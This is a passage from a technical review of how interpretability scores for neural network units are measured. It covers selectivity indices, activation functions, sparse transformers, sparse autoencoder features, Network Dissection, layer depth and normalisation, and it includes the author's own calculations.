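A unit that responds equally to everything scores 0, and a unit that responds to only one class scores 1. But a unit that fires on a single image also scores 1, because its mean activation on every other class is zero. A perfect dog detector therefore gets the same score as a unit that fires on only one dog image.

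The chance level therefore rises steeply as units become sparser. Suppose there are 1,000 classes with 50 images each, and a meaningless unit outputs 1 on randomly chosen images and 0 on the others. The preferred class is the one with the highest mean, as usual. If the unit fires on 0.1% of the images, its selectivity averages about 0.94, and if it fires on 20%, about 0.33 (own calculation). A layer could therefore score as more selective just because its units fire less often.

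The index also requires activations that are never negative. With means of 0.3 and −0.1, it equals 0.4/0.2, or 2. With means of 0.3 and −0.29 it equals 59, and with 0.3 and −0.4 it equals −7. The index is therefore unsuitable for GELU units, gated units and any unit read before its ReLU. Adding a constant to make all activations positive doesn't help, because the result depends on the constant. Adding 0.1 to the means in the first example gives a selectivity of 1, and adding 1 gives 0.18 (own calculation).

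### Activation functions compared on known clusters

The best way to separate the effect of an activation function from the effect of the score is to test it where the right answer is known. Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) did this with artificial data in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*. Each input has 60 coordinates and belongs to one of 25 clusters. One coordinate identifies the cluster, and another, different for each cluster, determines the value the network has to predict. They trained networks with a single hidden layer of 4,096 units and varied the activation function.

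They call a unit specialised if its weights point almost entirely along the two coordinates of one cluster (a cosine of at least 0.9). For each specialised unit they then compute a monosemanticity score, the share of the unit's activation energy that comes from its own cluster $c$:

$$M = \frac{E[h^2 \mid c]}{\sum_{r=1}^{25} E[h^2 \mid r]}.$$

Here $h$ is the unit's output. Squaring makes the score valid for negative outputs, so, unlike the selectivity index, it works for all four activation functions. The weights determine the cluster, so nobody picks the best of 25 clusters after seeing the activations. A unit that fires equally on everything scores 0.04.

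The table gives averages over three training runs. "Active" units are the smallest set that accounts for 99.9% of the units' total importance. The last column, calculated for this report, is the product of the two columns before it.

| Activation function | Active units | Specialised, of active | Mean $M$ of specialised | $M$ > 0.5, of specialised | Specialised with $M$ > 0.5, of active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
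| ReLU | 3,879 | 15.7% | 0.65 | 65.7% | 10% |
| GELU | 431 | 77.7% | 0.44 | 45.7% | 36% |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44.3% | 0.95 | 95.6% | 42% |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 57.7% | 0.67 | 71.8% | 41% |

The ranking of the four activation functions depends on the measure, and almost any of them could come first in a paper that reported only one. GELU has the largest share of specialised units, but those units have the lowest monosemanticity. ReLU has the smallest share of specialised units among its active units, but it has the most specialised units with $M$ above 0.5, about 400 against 100 to 170 for the others (own calculation), because many more of its units are active.

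ReGLU's high monosemanticity plausibly comes from its gate, which can detect a cluster while the unit's value tracks the coordinate that matters for that cluster. When the gate is closed, the output is exactly zero. The coordinate also varies in every other cluster, so a ReLU or GELU unit that tracks it will fire there too unless a negative offset suppresses it (own argument). The difference between ReGLU and SwiGLU is consistent with this explanation, since SwiGLU's gate never closes completely.

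In this experiment, specialised weights don't guarantee specialised firing. More than half of the GELU units whose weights point at a single cluster get most of their energy from the other 24. We can't infer from these results whether people would find gated units easier to understand, because the experiment has no judge and no natural images, and its clusters are well separated.

### The Sparse Transformer

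*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) tested sparsity on language by training small five-layer models on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-4. In the main model, each layer has 8,192 feedforward neurons, and a TopK step after the ReLU lets only eight of them fire at each token. The dense versions have no TopK step.

The detection test covered 100 randomly chosen neurons per model. The language model GPT-4o-mini described each neuron, then used the description to sort 20 new examples into the 10 where the neuron was active and the 10 where it was silent. The score is the share it sorted correctly, and guessing gives 0.5.

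| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% interval | Chance-corrected (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, 8 neurons active | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82 to 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Dense, same width | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61 to 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Dense, same prediction loss | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Dense, smallest | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51 to 0.61 | 0.13 |

The sparse model scores 0.2 higher than the dense model of the same width, a gap far larger than sampling 100 neurons could produce. This is strong evidence that the sparse neurons are easier to describe. Korznikov and colleagues report a 43% improvement in raw score over the dense model with the same loss. Measured from the chance level, the sparse model's score is about three and a half times as high as that dense model's.

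They also looked at 20 random neurons by hand, at several activation levels, not only the highest, and found a specific concept for each. One neuron responds to verbs of planning, one to the moral at the end of a story and one to loud noises. This makes it less likely that the descriptions fit only the examples that activate a neuron most strongly.

The balanced test still makes sparse neurons look better than they are. The average neuron in the sparse model fires on 0.1% of tokens. If GPT-4o-mini's mistakes are evenly split between active and silent examples, and the same error rates apply to single tokens, it would produce about 158 false positives for each token it correctly marks, a precision of 0.006. If a neuron in the dense model of the same width fires on 20% of tokens (an invented figure), the precision would be 0.33. Precision would therefore be much lower for the sparse neurons,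 although it would be 6.4 times the chance level, compared with 1.7 times for the dense ones (own calculations).

Silent examples may also be easier to reject for a sparse neuron. If a neuron fires only on loud noises, ten random excerpts from children's stories will rarely contain anything similar, so even a vague description such as "something sudden" would distinguish them from the active examples. A neuron that fires on a fifth of all tokens has silent examples that resemble its active ones. Matching silent and active examples by topic would show how much of the score gap between sparse and dense neurons remains.

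Korznikov and colleagues trained one model per configuration, all with the same random seed, so the intervals don't cover variation between training runs. The sparse model needs eight times as many neurons per layer as the dense model to reach the same loss. They estimate from a fit to 35 models that cutting the active neurons from 64 to 8 requires about 2.3 times the width to keep the loss constant.

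The researchers also trained a dense layer to imitate the sparse one and found that each dense neuron combined about 150 sparse neurons. If a dense neuron fired whenever any of those 150 did, it would be active on up to 15% of tokens (own calculation). Combining sparse neurons would then cause both the high activation rate and the muddled description, which is a good reason to expect a link between sparsity and interpretability in language models.

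The link may be weaker when an activation function only encourages sparsity. SoLU, which Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022, reduces neurons' average activity without setting weak activations to zero. According to Korznikov and colleagues, the SoLU paper included a warning that lower activity can mask a neuron's unrelated meanings instead of removing them. A neuron could respond strongly to one thing and weakly to ten others, and the next layer could still use the weak responses by giving them large weights. Any score based on the strongest examples would rate that neuron as clear (own argument).

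### Dense features in sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are trained to produce rarely active features, yet some of their features fire very often. Sun and Stolfo (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found evidence that this density comes from the language model, although researchers had suspected it was an accident of training. When they removed the part of the activations that the dense features describe and trained a new autoencoder on what was left, few dense features appeared.

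Some dense features track position in the text, some adjust how uncertain the next-word prediction is, and others mark parts of speech or promote words with a certain letter. Many would score badly on a description test for reasons unrelated to how simple they are. For example, the passages that most activate a position feature have no topic in common, so a describer who looks for a shared topic will fail, even though "fires early in the text" would be accurate (own argument).

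Sun and Stolfo also found that dense features tend to come in opposite pairs that together reconstruct one direction. An autoencoder whose features can't be negative needs two of them to represent a quantity that varies both ways. The lowest activations of a single unit that takes both signs show a clear opposite pole, but when the same direction is split into two features, each feature's lowest activations are full of ties at zero. In the forced-choice task, the elimination strategy therefore works for the single unit and may fail for the pair, even though the network's information is the same (own argument).

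Colin and colleagues cite this work for their rule excluding features active on more than 10% of patches, which removed between 7 and 90 candidates per model. Given what Sun and Stolfo found, the excluded features may well be meaningful. Excluding them makes the remaining features more alike, but the score then doesn't cover everything the model uses.

### Different kinds of sparsity in image models

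Studies of image models measured different kinds of sparsity, so their results seem to conflict. A unit can be sparse across images or across positions within an image. A fog detector is inactive on most images but active across the whole frame when it fires, so it is sparse only across images. A unit that responds to the top left corner of every photograph is sparse only across positions.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* tested whether sparse units get higher human scores in the forced-choice task. It measured sparsity as the share of positions with no positive activation and as the share of images with none anywhere in the activation map. Neither measure was meaningfully related to the scores in any network. Local contrast within the activation map had correlations with the scores between −0.24 and 0.14, so units with more concentrated activation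 didn't score consistently higher either.

These results rule out a strong link within a network but not a weak one. With 84 units, a correlation must exceed about 0.21 to be significant at the 5% level, and noise in the human answers would shrink a true correlation of 0.25 to about 0.2 (own calculation). The share of images on which a unit is silent may also vary too little to be useful. If a unit is active at 5% of the positions in a 14 × 14 map, and the positions are independent, it is silent on almost no images. Real activations are clustered, which makes silence more common, but only units that are active quite rarely would stand out on this measure.

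Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, found that units scored higher when their five most activating images lay close together on a two-dimensional map. They scored each unit by how similar those images are according to LPIPS, a model of visual similarity. They built the map from the same LPIPS similarities, so the correlation is almost guaranteed and mostly confirms that the map preserves them.

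They also found, more informatively, that units that tended to fire when the others were quiet had higher interpretability scores. They measured this tendency by correlating each unit's activation with the average activation of the population. This measure doesn't use LPIPS, so the result isn't circular. However, the result covers 256 units in an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on the small images of CIFAR-10, and Klindt and colleagues found that LPIPS matches human judgements well only in early layers.

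Colin and colleagues report by far the strongest link, between interpretability and locality, which is how concentrated a feature's activation is in a small region of the image. They measure it on heatmaps with the Hoyer metric. For a heatmap $x$ with $n$ pixels,

$$H = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \lVert x\rVert_1/\lVert x\rVert_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1},$$

where $\lVert x\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values and $\lVert x\rVert_2$ the square root of the sum of squares. $H$ is 0 for a uniform heatmap and 1 if a single pixel holds everything. If a share $a$ of the pixels has one value and the rest are zero, $H$ is close to $1 - \sqrt{a}$, which gives 0.9 for 1% of the pixels and 0.5 for 25% (own derivation).

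Across the six models, average locality correlates at 0.91 with the click scores, at 0.99 with the plausibility of people's descriptions and at 0.82 with the agreement between people's descriptions. Colin and colleagues call these Spearman correlations, which use only ranks. With six models and no ties, a Spearman correlation can only be 1, 0.94, 0.89, 0.83 and so on, so the reported values are presumably ordinary correlations (own calculation), which are more sensitive to a single extreme model. Colin and colleagues also test 11 possible predictors against each of the three scores. After a Bonferroni correction for 33 tests, only the correlation with plausibility remains significant.

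One weakness of the Hoyer metric as a measure of locality is that it ignores where the pixels are, so scattering the same hot pixels over the whole image leaves $H$ unchanged. As a check, Colin and colleagues measured how well the heatmaps compress, since grouped activations take less space. The correlations went in the expected direction, but only the correlation with agreement was significant (−0.88).

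The metric is also very sensitive to the background. For a heatmap with 1% of its pixels at 1 and the rest at zero, raising the background to 0.2 lowers $H$ from 0.90 to 0.07 (own calculation). RISE averages over random masks, so the background is rarely exactly zero. Unless the heatmaps are first shifted to a common background level, a difference in average $H$ between two models may reflect how their features react to masking more than how focal those features are.

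The plausibility score's use of image crops doesn't explain the result. The score compares a description with small crops around the hottest point of each heatmap, which could favour focal features because a crop captures a dog's nose better than a whole landscape. But when Colin and colleagues repeated the scoring with full images, the order of the models stayed the same, except that the two supervised models at the top swapped places.

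The conflict with the human study may arise because the comparisons are made at different levels. Colin and colleagues correlate the averages of six models, while *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* correlates single units within a network. The six models differ in training data and objective as well as average locality, and any of these could raise the scores. The tasks also differ, since a focal feature directly helps someone who has to click on the right place, but choosing between two whole images doesn't require locating anything. Colin and colleagues already have click scores and heatmaps for hundreds of features in each model. Correlating the two within each model would show whether focal features are easier to understand or merely more common in models that are easier to understand for other reasons.

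## Can early and late layers be scored on one scale?

Comparing two layers of one network avoids some of the problems of comparing two networks, because both layers come from the same training run. But early and late layers differ in more than how understandable their units are, and these other differences can each affect a score. In most convolutional networks, later layers have coarser activation maps, each position on the map responds to a larger part of the image, and the units respond to different kinds of concept.

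### Map resolution

A 13 × 13 activation map, the size in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, divides the image into 169 cells that each cover 0.59% of it. A 7 × 7 map, the size at the end of a ResNet, has 49 cells that each cover 2.04%. If a unit responds perfectly to an object that fills 0.2% of the image, and the scorer marks the whole cell containing it, the IoU is at most 0.2/0.59, or 0.34, on the finer map and 0.2/2.04, or 0.10, on the coarser one (own calculation).

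Network Dissection softens this limit by enlarging the map with bilinear interpolation. Zhou and colleagues anchor the interpolation at the centre of each position's receptive field, which is the region of the image that can influence that position. Suppose one position is active and its neighbours output zero, and let $t$ be the threshold divided by the active position's value. The mask then covers

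$$A = 4\,(1 - t + t\ln t)$$

cells (own derivation). If the activation is twice the threshold, the mask covers 0.61 of a cell, and the highest possible IoU rises to 0.55 on the 13 × 13 map and 0.16 on the 7 × 7 map. At about 1.27 times the threshold, the mask on the coarser map shrinks to the size of the object, so area no longer limits the IoU.

An object's position relative to the cell centres still matters. Bilinear interpolation can produce peaks only at these centres, so every patch of the mask contains at least one. A randomly placed object that fills 0.2% of the image contains a centre 34% of the time on the finer map and 10% on the coarser one (own calculation). If the object lies between centres, any patch that reaches it also covers some background.

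Average IoU favours the fine maps of early layers when concepts are small. Counts of unique detectors are less biased, because the IoU cut-off is only 0.04. A unit on a 7 × 7 map can reach that cut-off for an object that fills as little as 0.08% of the image, even if its mask is made up of whole cells. This bias doesn't arise between the layers of a standard vision transformer, since the number of patches stays the same throughout.

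### Receptive fields and kinds of concept

A unit can't recognise a bus if it sees only a few pixels of it. The width $r_l$ of the receptive field in layer $l$ grows with the filter widths $k$ and the strides $s$ (the steps by which filters move):

$$r_l = r_{l-1} + (k_l - 1)\prod_{i<l} s_i.$$

In VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional layers, the receptive field is 3 pixels wide in the first layer, 132 in conv5_1 and 196 in conv5_3, the last convolutional layer, for an image 224 pixels wide (own calculation).

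Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, counted the concepts that each layer of a VGG-16 detects after training on scene recognition. Units in conv5_3 match 51 kinds of object and 22 kinds of object part. Two layers earlier, in conv5_1, they match 28 kinds of object and 25 kinds of part. Which layer scores higher therefore depends on whether the vocabulary contains objects or only parts, though the difference for parts is just three concepts. The larger receptive field of conv5_3 is a plausible reason for the shift from parts to objects, but conv5_3 also involves two more layers of processing, and the counts can't separate the two explanations.

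Receptive fields also affect the forced-choice task, where the judge sees whole images. An early channel that detects thin diagonal lines might be easy to understand from close-up patches but hard from nine photographs of streets and forests (own argument).

### Poor labels for early layers

Broden has only 11 colours and 47 textures, so a layer made up entirely of colour and texture detectors could have at most 58 unique detectors. The common colours also cover so many pixels that a unit's mask can barely reach the 0.04 cut-off for them, if at all.

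Zhou and colleagues used human raters to test how much the labels matter in AlexNet. Three raters each looked at the image patches that most activated a unit and wrote a short phrase with a confidence rating. The researchers kept the most common phrase, or the most confident one if the raters disagreed. A unit counted as interpretable if other raters judged its phrase valid. For these units, raters also voted on whether a phrase described most of the highlighted patches in 15 images, without knowing whether it came from a person or Network Dissection.

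| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable units | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |
| Share (own calculation) | 59% | 49% | 64% | 67% | 76% |
| Colour or texture units | 55 | 98 | 108 | 91 | 35 |
| Object units | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Approval of human labels | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
| Approval of automatic labels | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

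Approval of the automatic labels rises by 34 points from conv1 to conv5, but approval of the human labels for the same units rises by only 9. Most of the apparent improvement with depth therefore comes from the quality of the automatic labels. However, the comparison favors the human labels, because this part of the test only included units whose human descriptions raters had already accepted.

About 13 points of the 34-point rise from conv1 to conv5 come from the change from colours and textures to objects, and the other 21 come from better labels within each kind of concept. If conv1's automatic labels for each kind of concept had been approved as often as conv5's, they would have scored 58% overall (own calculation).

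Textures remain difficult to label automatically even in the last layer, conv5, where raters approved 96% of the human labels for texture units but only 39% of the automatic ones. Raters described one conv4 unit as "horizontal lines", but Network Dissection labelled it "crosswalk", presumably because Broden had no closer match.

More than half of conv1's units were interpretable to people, so a low Network Dissection score in an early layer is weak evidence that its units are hard to understand. The share rises with depth, and the difference between conv2 and conv5 is far too large to be chance. The human data therefore support a real advantage for late layers, but a smaller one than the detector counts suggest.

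### Machine scores by depth

The MIS needs no labels, so a missing label can't lower it. Zimmermann and colleagues plotted each layer's average MIS against its relative depth for their 835 models. The average starts high, falls in the first fifth of the network, rises steadily and drops again in the last tenth. They left out the first and last layers of every model, so the high scores at the start come from early layers other than the first.

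They summarise the result as "Deeper Layers are More Interpretable" and report a correlation of 0.85 between depth and score for convolutional and linear layers. They calculated this from averages, after sorting the layers by depth into 30 bins with equal numbers of layers. Across individual layers, the correlation is 0.38. Depth therefore accounts for 72% of the variation between bin averages but only 14% of the variation between individual layers (own calculation). The correlation drops similarly for layers with batch normalisation or layer normalisation, while layers with group normalisation show no clear trend in either analysis.

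A single correlation is also a poor summary of a curve with two turning points. Someone looking for a network's most interpretable layer would do better to avoid layers near 20% depth and in the last 10% than to go as deep as possible.

The early layers' high scores may come partly from something other than learning, since the untrained ResNet-50 already scored well above chance and its early layers didn't improve during the first epoch. Scoring each layer of an untrained copy of each network would show how much of the curve exists before training. The chance level may also vary with depth. If a channel mostly tracks average colour, its least activating images share the opposite colour, which makes it easy to answer by elimination. Early layers would then have a higher chance level than late ones, and correcting for chance would lower their scores more (own argument). Colin and colleagues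 measured one baseline per network, which can't show a difference between layers.

Because the models are pooled, the curve also mostly describes very deep ones: a model with 200 layers contributes ten times as many points as one with 20. The curve also combines convolutional layers with linear layers, which score slightly higher on average. If linear layers tend to come later in networks that have both, the score will rise with depth for that reason alone (own argument). Plotting a separate curve for each model and layer type would solve both problems, and it could be done with existing scores.

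### Human scores by depth

In a human study of nine models, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* found a substantial correlation between a layer's position and its score in only two, a ResNet and a vision transformer, both trained with CLIP's method. Later layers scored higher in both models. The correlations were much smaller in versions of the same architectures trained on ImageNet.

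The study concludes that training on very large datasets might make later layers more interpretable and early layers less so. The comparison can't isolate the effect of dataset size, because CLIP also has a different training objective, matching images with captions. Still, these pairs give some of the best evidence on depth, since relative depth means nearly the same thing for both models in a pair.

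The human study found no trend in the other seven models, but this doesn't contradict the MIS results because the study had little power to detect one. It sampled 84 units per model by drawing a layer at random and then a unit from that layer. ResNet-50 has roughly 120 layers of the kinds the study sampled, so 84 draws cover about 60 of them, with an average of 1.4 units each, and a "layer average" is often the score of a single unit. If true layer averages have a standard deviation of 0.05 (an assumed figure) and single units have one of 0.15, as in the study's pilot, a true correlation of 0.38 would appear as about 0.15, below the roughly 0.25 needed for significance at the 5% level with 60 layers (own calculation).

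The two studies also sampled different layers. The human study used only the last layers of each block in GoogLeNet and only the feedforward layers in vision transformers, whereas Zimmermann and colleagues report using the linear layers in the attention heads. The 835 models differ widely in their training data. If large-scale pretraining produces a strong trend and ordinary ImageNet training a weak one, the pooled curve could show a moderate trend that describes neither group.

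Network averages also depend on how units are sampled. Convolutional networks usually have more units in later layers, so an average over all units gives those layers more weight than an average that treats every layer equally. If late layers score higher, the average over all units will be higher for the same network. An MIS average over all units and a human average over randomly drawn layers therefore measure slightly different quantities.

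### Relative depth as an alignment rule

Comparing layers across networks requires a rule for which layers correspond, usually relative depth. Layer $l$ of $L$ scored layers gets the position $(l-1)/(L-1)$, so the first is at 0 and the last at 1. This rule is easy to apply and needs no data, but it assumes that networks of different depths go through the same stages at the same relative pace.

Receptive fields show how badly that assumption can fail. In VGG-16, conv5_1 has a relative depth of 0.83 and a receptive field of 132 pixels. ResNet-50 reaches a receptive field of that size about halfway through, and at a relative depth of 0.83 its receptive field is wider than the image (own calculation). Comparing the two networks at 0.83 would therefore match the VGG-16 layer with the most part detectors with ResNet-50 units that can respond to an entire scene.

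The mismatch is worse between networks with different tasks. Bau and colleagues also examined the generator of a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a random vector into a picture of a kitchen. Its units match the most objects and parts in the fifth of 15 layers, at a relative depth of 0.29 (own calculation), while object detectors in the VGG-16 classifier peak at a relative depth of 1. Because a classifier takes pixels as input and a generator produces them as output, comparing layers at the same relative depth means comparing units for colours and edges in one network with units for objects in the other.

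Relative depth isn't precisely defined for layers that run in parallel, as the human study notes about GoogLeNet. Each of GoogLeNet's Inception blocks sends its input through several branches with different filter sizes and joins the results, so a layer's position depends on whether layers are counted along the longest branch or the shortest. Channels in the same block's output can also have very different receptive fields. Where neighboring map positions are 16 input pixels apart, a 5 × 5 filter widens the receptive field by 64 pixels and a 1 × 1 filter doesn't widen it at all (own calculation).

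Matching layers by receptive field would remove these errors for convolutional networks. However, the receptive field formula gives only an upper limit, and the pixels that influence a unit may occupy a much smaller area. In a vision transformer, attention lets every patch draw on every other from the first layer onwards, so all layers have the same theoretical receptive field and can't be distinguished by it. An experimenter could instead change parts of the image and measure how far from a unit's centre a change still affects its response (own suggestion).

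Another option is to match layers by what they represent. In representational similarity analysis, researchers show the same images to two systems and record how differently each system responds to every pair of images. The correlation between the two tables of differences measures how alike the systems are, even when the layers being compared have different numbers of units. If the differences are straight-line distances, rotating a layer's activation space doesn't change its table, so the match doesn't depend on the axes that determine the interpretability score.

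*Correspondence between Monkey Visual Cortices and Layers of a Saliency Map Model* used such tables to compare VGG-16 with three areas of the monkey visual system: V1 (early), V4 (intermediate) and IT (late). Similarity to V1 fell with depth, while similarity to V4 rose up to the fourth group of convolutional layers. From the fifth group on, the network resembled IT more than V1, but V4 remained the closest match from the fourth group through to the later fully connected layers. The order is roughly right, but many layers, including the deepest, share V4 as their closest match. A similarity rule can therefore leave several candidates for the same comparison, and the choice between them could change the result.

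An experimenter can also compare only units that respond to the same kind of concept. In the AlexNet data, raters approved 92% of the human labels for colour units in conv1 and 100% in conv5, and 68% and 96% of those for texture units. Conv5 scored higher for both kinds, and a shift from textures to objects can't explain that. But conv5 had only 12 colour units and 23 texture units, and the units people call texture detectors there may respond to more distinctive patterns than those in conv1.

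## Does a channel's score depend on where it is read and on normalisation?

In a ResNet block, a channel's values come out of a convolution, then pass through batch normalisation and usually a ReLU. A scorer can record them after any of these steps. Each step changes the values, but most scores depend only on how the inputs rank by value, so some steps cannot affect those scores.

### Scaling, shifting and flipping a channel

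At test time, batch normalisation uses a mean and variance stored during training instead of those of the current batch, and a channel's value $x$ becomes

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the stored mean and variance, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Everything except $x$ is fixed, so the step is just a scale and a shift.

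If $\gamma$ is positive, the values keep their order. The mean over the grid scales and shifts in the same way, so the images keep their order too. Network Dissection's threshold also scales and shifts with the values, as do the interpolated values, because the weights in bilinear interpolation add up to one. The mask therefore stays identical (own derivation). This holds only for a finished network; Bau and colleagues counted fewer detectors in a network trained with batch normalisation.

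Nothing stops $\gamma$ from being negative. The ranking then turns upside down, and the channel's mask covers the positions where it used to be lowest, so its IoU changes. The MIS does not change. The most and least activating images trade places, which swaps $E^+$ with $E^-$ and $q^+$ with $q^-$. Writing the new quantities with a prime,

$$\Delta_+' = s(q^-,E^-) - s(q^-,E^+) = -\Delta_-, \qquad \Delta_-' = s(q^+,E^-) - s(q^+,E^+) = -\Delta_+,$$

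and therefore $\Delta_+' - \Delta_-' = \Delta_+ - \Delta_-$ (own derivation). The recipe that Zimmermann and colleagues give for building tasks treats the two ends of the ranking alike, so the whole score carries over. The MIS cannot tell a channel that fires on corn from one that corn switches off.

The chance correction for human scores is not symmetric under a sign flip, because the control experiment removed only the strongly activating examples. If a channel's sign were flipped, the control would remove the other set of examples, so the channel could get a different baseline with the same raw score (own argument).

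The table, derived for this report, shows which scores stay the same under each operation. For the sparse autoencoder (SAE), "same" means that an autoencoder retrained on the altered layer can learn the same features.

| Operation on the channels | IoU | AUROC, fixed label | MIS | Correlation with a prediction | Class selectivity | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive scale, different for each | same | same | same | same | same | can change |
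| Shift | same | same | same | same | changes | same |
| Sign flip | changes | 1 − AUROC | same | changes sign | changes | same |
| ReLU at each position | can change | can change | can change | can change | can change | can change |
| Layer normalisation | can change | can change | can change | can change | can change | can change |
| Random rotation of the layer | can change | can change | can change | can change | can change | same |

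An autoencoder minimises squared error, so channels with large values affect what it learns more than channels with small values. Rescaling the channels therefore changes what the autoencoder learns, although the ranking of inputs within each channel stays the same. Rotating the channels changes those rankings but not what the autoencoder learns.

### Layer normalisation and ReLU

Layer normalisation uses the mean $m(x)$ and spread $s(x)$ across the units for one input:

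$$y_k = \gamma_k\,\frac{x_k - m(x)}{s(x)} + \beta_k.$$

Since $m$ and $s$ differ from input to input, normalisation can change the order in which a unit ranks images. Suppose a unit outputs 3 on image A and 2 on image B. If the layer's mean and spread are 1 and 4 on A, but 0 and 1 on B, the normalised values are 0.5 and 2, so B ranks above A (own calculation, before $\gamma_k$ and $\beta_k$). A high normalised value means that the unit is strong relative to the rest of its layer on that input. Group normalisation does the same within groups of channels, so it can also reorder images.

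A ReLU never reverses the order of two values, but it can reverse the ranking of two images if the scorer averages over positions afterwards. Suppose that, on a grid of four positions, image A has the values 4, −2, −2 and −2, and image B has 0.5 everywhere. Before the ReLU, the means are −0.5 for A and 0.5 for B, so B ranks higher. After it, they are 1 and 0.5, so A ranks higher (own calculation). Reading before the ReLU favours images with a weak response everywhere, while reading after it favours images with a small, strong spot. Taking the maximum over the grid avoids the reversal but ignores how much of the image responds.

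Network Dissection doesn't average over positions, but it interpolates the activation map, so the ReLU can still change the size of its masks. Around an active position at twice the threshold, the mask covers 0.61 of a cell if the neighbours are zero, but only 0.14 if they are as far below zero as the active position is above it, because the interpolated values then fall off faster (own calculation). The same channel can therefore have a mask more than four times larger after the ReLU than before it.

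A negative $\gamma$ causes the most trouble when a ReLU follows, because batch normalisation gives the lowest values to the images with the highest convolution outputs, and the ReLU may set those values to zero. A label fitted to the convolution's output would then describe the end of the range that later layers don't receive. Multiplying each channel's convolution output by the sign of its $\gamma$ before scoring fixes this (own suggestion).

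### Layer types in the 835-model comparison

Zimmermann and colleagues compared the average MIS of the most common layer types. Linear layers scored highest, followed by convolutions, batch normalisation and layer normalisation. The differences are small but statistically significant.

It is odd that convolutions score higher than batch normalisation layers. If a convolution feeds directly into batch normalisation, each channel should have the same MIS before and after it, whatever the sign of $\gamma$, so the normalisation can't cause the gap for such pairs. Nearly constant channels are a small exception, because the rule for excluding them uses a fixed range threshold of $10^{-8}$, and scaling can move a channel across it.

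The difference more likely comes from what each average includes, although this explanation is inference and the paper doesn't test it. Many models have convolutions but no batch normalisation, so the two averages cover different sets of models. In a DenseNet, batch normalisation comes before the convolution and takes the joined outputs of several earlier layers, so the two layer types are also at different positions. Some software libraries combine batch normalisation and the activation function in one module. If the scorer recorded that module's output, the "batch normalisation" scores include the effect of a ReLU or a similar function, which can change how images rank.

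The same paper reports a result that fits this reading: while training a ResNet-50, Zimmermann and colleagues saw no general difference between convolutions and batch normalisation in how the MIS changed. Channels with equal scores at every epoch would have to behave this way, although similar changes don't show that the scores themselves were equal. A direct test would compare the score of each convolution channel with that of the batch normalisation channel it feeds. The two should match up to ties and rounding, and any larger difference would point to a fault in the recording.

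Normalising could itself lower layer normalisation's scores, since it can change how images rank on a channel. But layer normalisation in a transformer is usually applied to the residual stream, where training does little to favour the original axes, while the linear layers in the comparison are inside the attention heads. The gap in scores may be due mainly to this difference in axes (own argument).

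The same issue affects human scores. For most of its convolutional networks, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* sampled convolutions, normalisation layers and the outputs of skip-connection blocks. Its network averages therefore mix values from before and after a ReLU, in proportions that differ between networks.

### Neurons or learned directions

Even if every network is read at the same position, the channel may be the wrong thing to score. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them. A neuron then responds to several unrelated things. If one network mixes its features more than another, its neurons will score lower even when its features are just as understandable.

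Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested this with 481 participants on ResNet-50 and VGG-16. They picked 80 neurons per network and found a partner for each neuron among learned directions. To do so, they took the layer's activations $A$ on the 300 images that most activate the neuron and factorised them:

$$\min_{Z\ge 0,\;D\ge 0}\; \lVert A - ZD^{\top}\rVert_F .$$

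The ten columns of $D$ are directions in the layer, and $Z$ records how strongly each image uses them. The partner was the direction that was most often the strongest across the 300 images. Participants then did the forced-choice task with images for either the neuron or its partner.

The learned directions scored consistently higher than neurons, and their advantage grew with depth. ResNet-50 was the more interpretable network when participants judged learned directions, but not when they judged neurons.

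The design somewhat favours the learned directions. To find a partner's top images, the experimenters ranked 2,900 images, of which 2,500 were the neuron's own most activating ones. The partner's top images therefore had to score high on both the neuron and the direction, while the neuron's had to score high only on the neuron. The partner was also the dominant pattern out of ten, not a random one (own argument). Both networks went through the same procedure, so this bias weakens the general case for learned directions more than it weakens the result about how the networks rank.

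To explain the change of order, Colin and colleagues measured how closely each direction lines up with a single neuron. They applied the Hoyer metric to the direction's weights, whereas the 2026 study of six models applies it to heatmaps. A direction along a single neuron scores 1. ResNet-50's directions were less aligned with its neurons than VGG-16's were, which suggests more mixing in ResNet-50.

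This measure depends on the scale of the channels. In a layer of two neurons, a direction that uses both equally has an alignment of 0. Multiplying one neuron's output by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged but raises the alignment to 0.77 (own calculation). The standard VGG-16 has no batch normalisation to even out the scales of its channels, so unequal scales could make it look more aligned than it is. Rescaling every channel to the same spread before the factorisation would show whether they do.

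There are theoretical reasons to expect different amounts of mixing. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, study a classifier whose inputs come from hidden variables. They prove that each neuron encodes exactly one variable if there are as many neurons as variables, activations can't be negative, and training favours small activations. The proof also assumes that the hidden variables are non-negative and that activations have a fixed variance within each class.

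An example shows why mixing is a disadvantage under these conditions. Let two hidden variables be independent and exponentially distributed with mean 1. A neuron that copies one of them has variance 1 and a mean squared output of 2. A neuron that outputs their sum divided by $\sqrt{2}$ has the same variance but a mean squared output of 3 (own calculation). A neuron that outputs their difference would avoid this increase, but it would need negative values.

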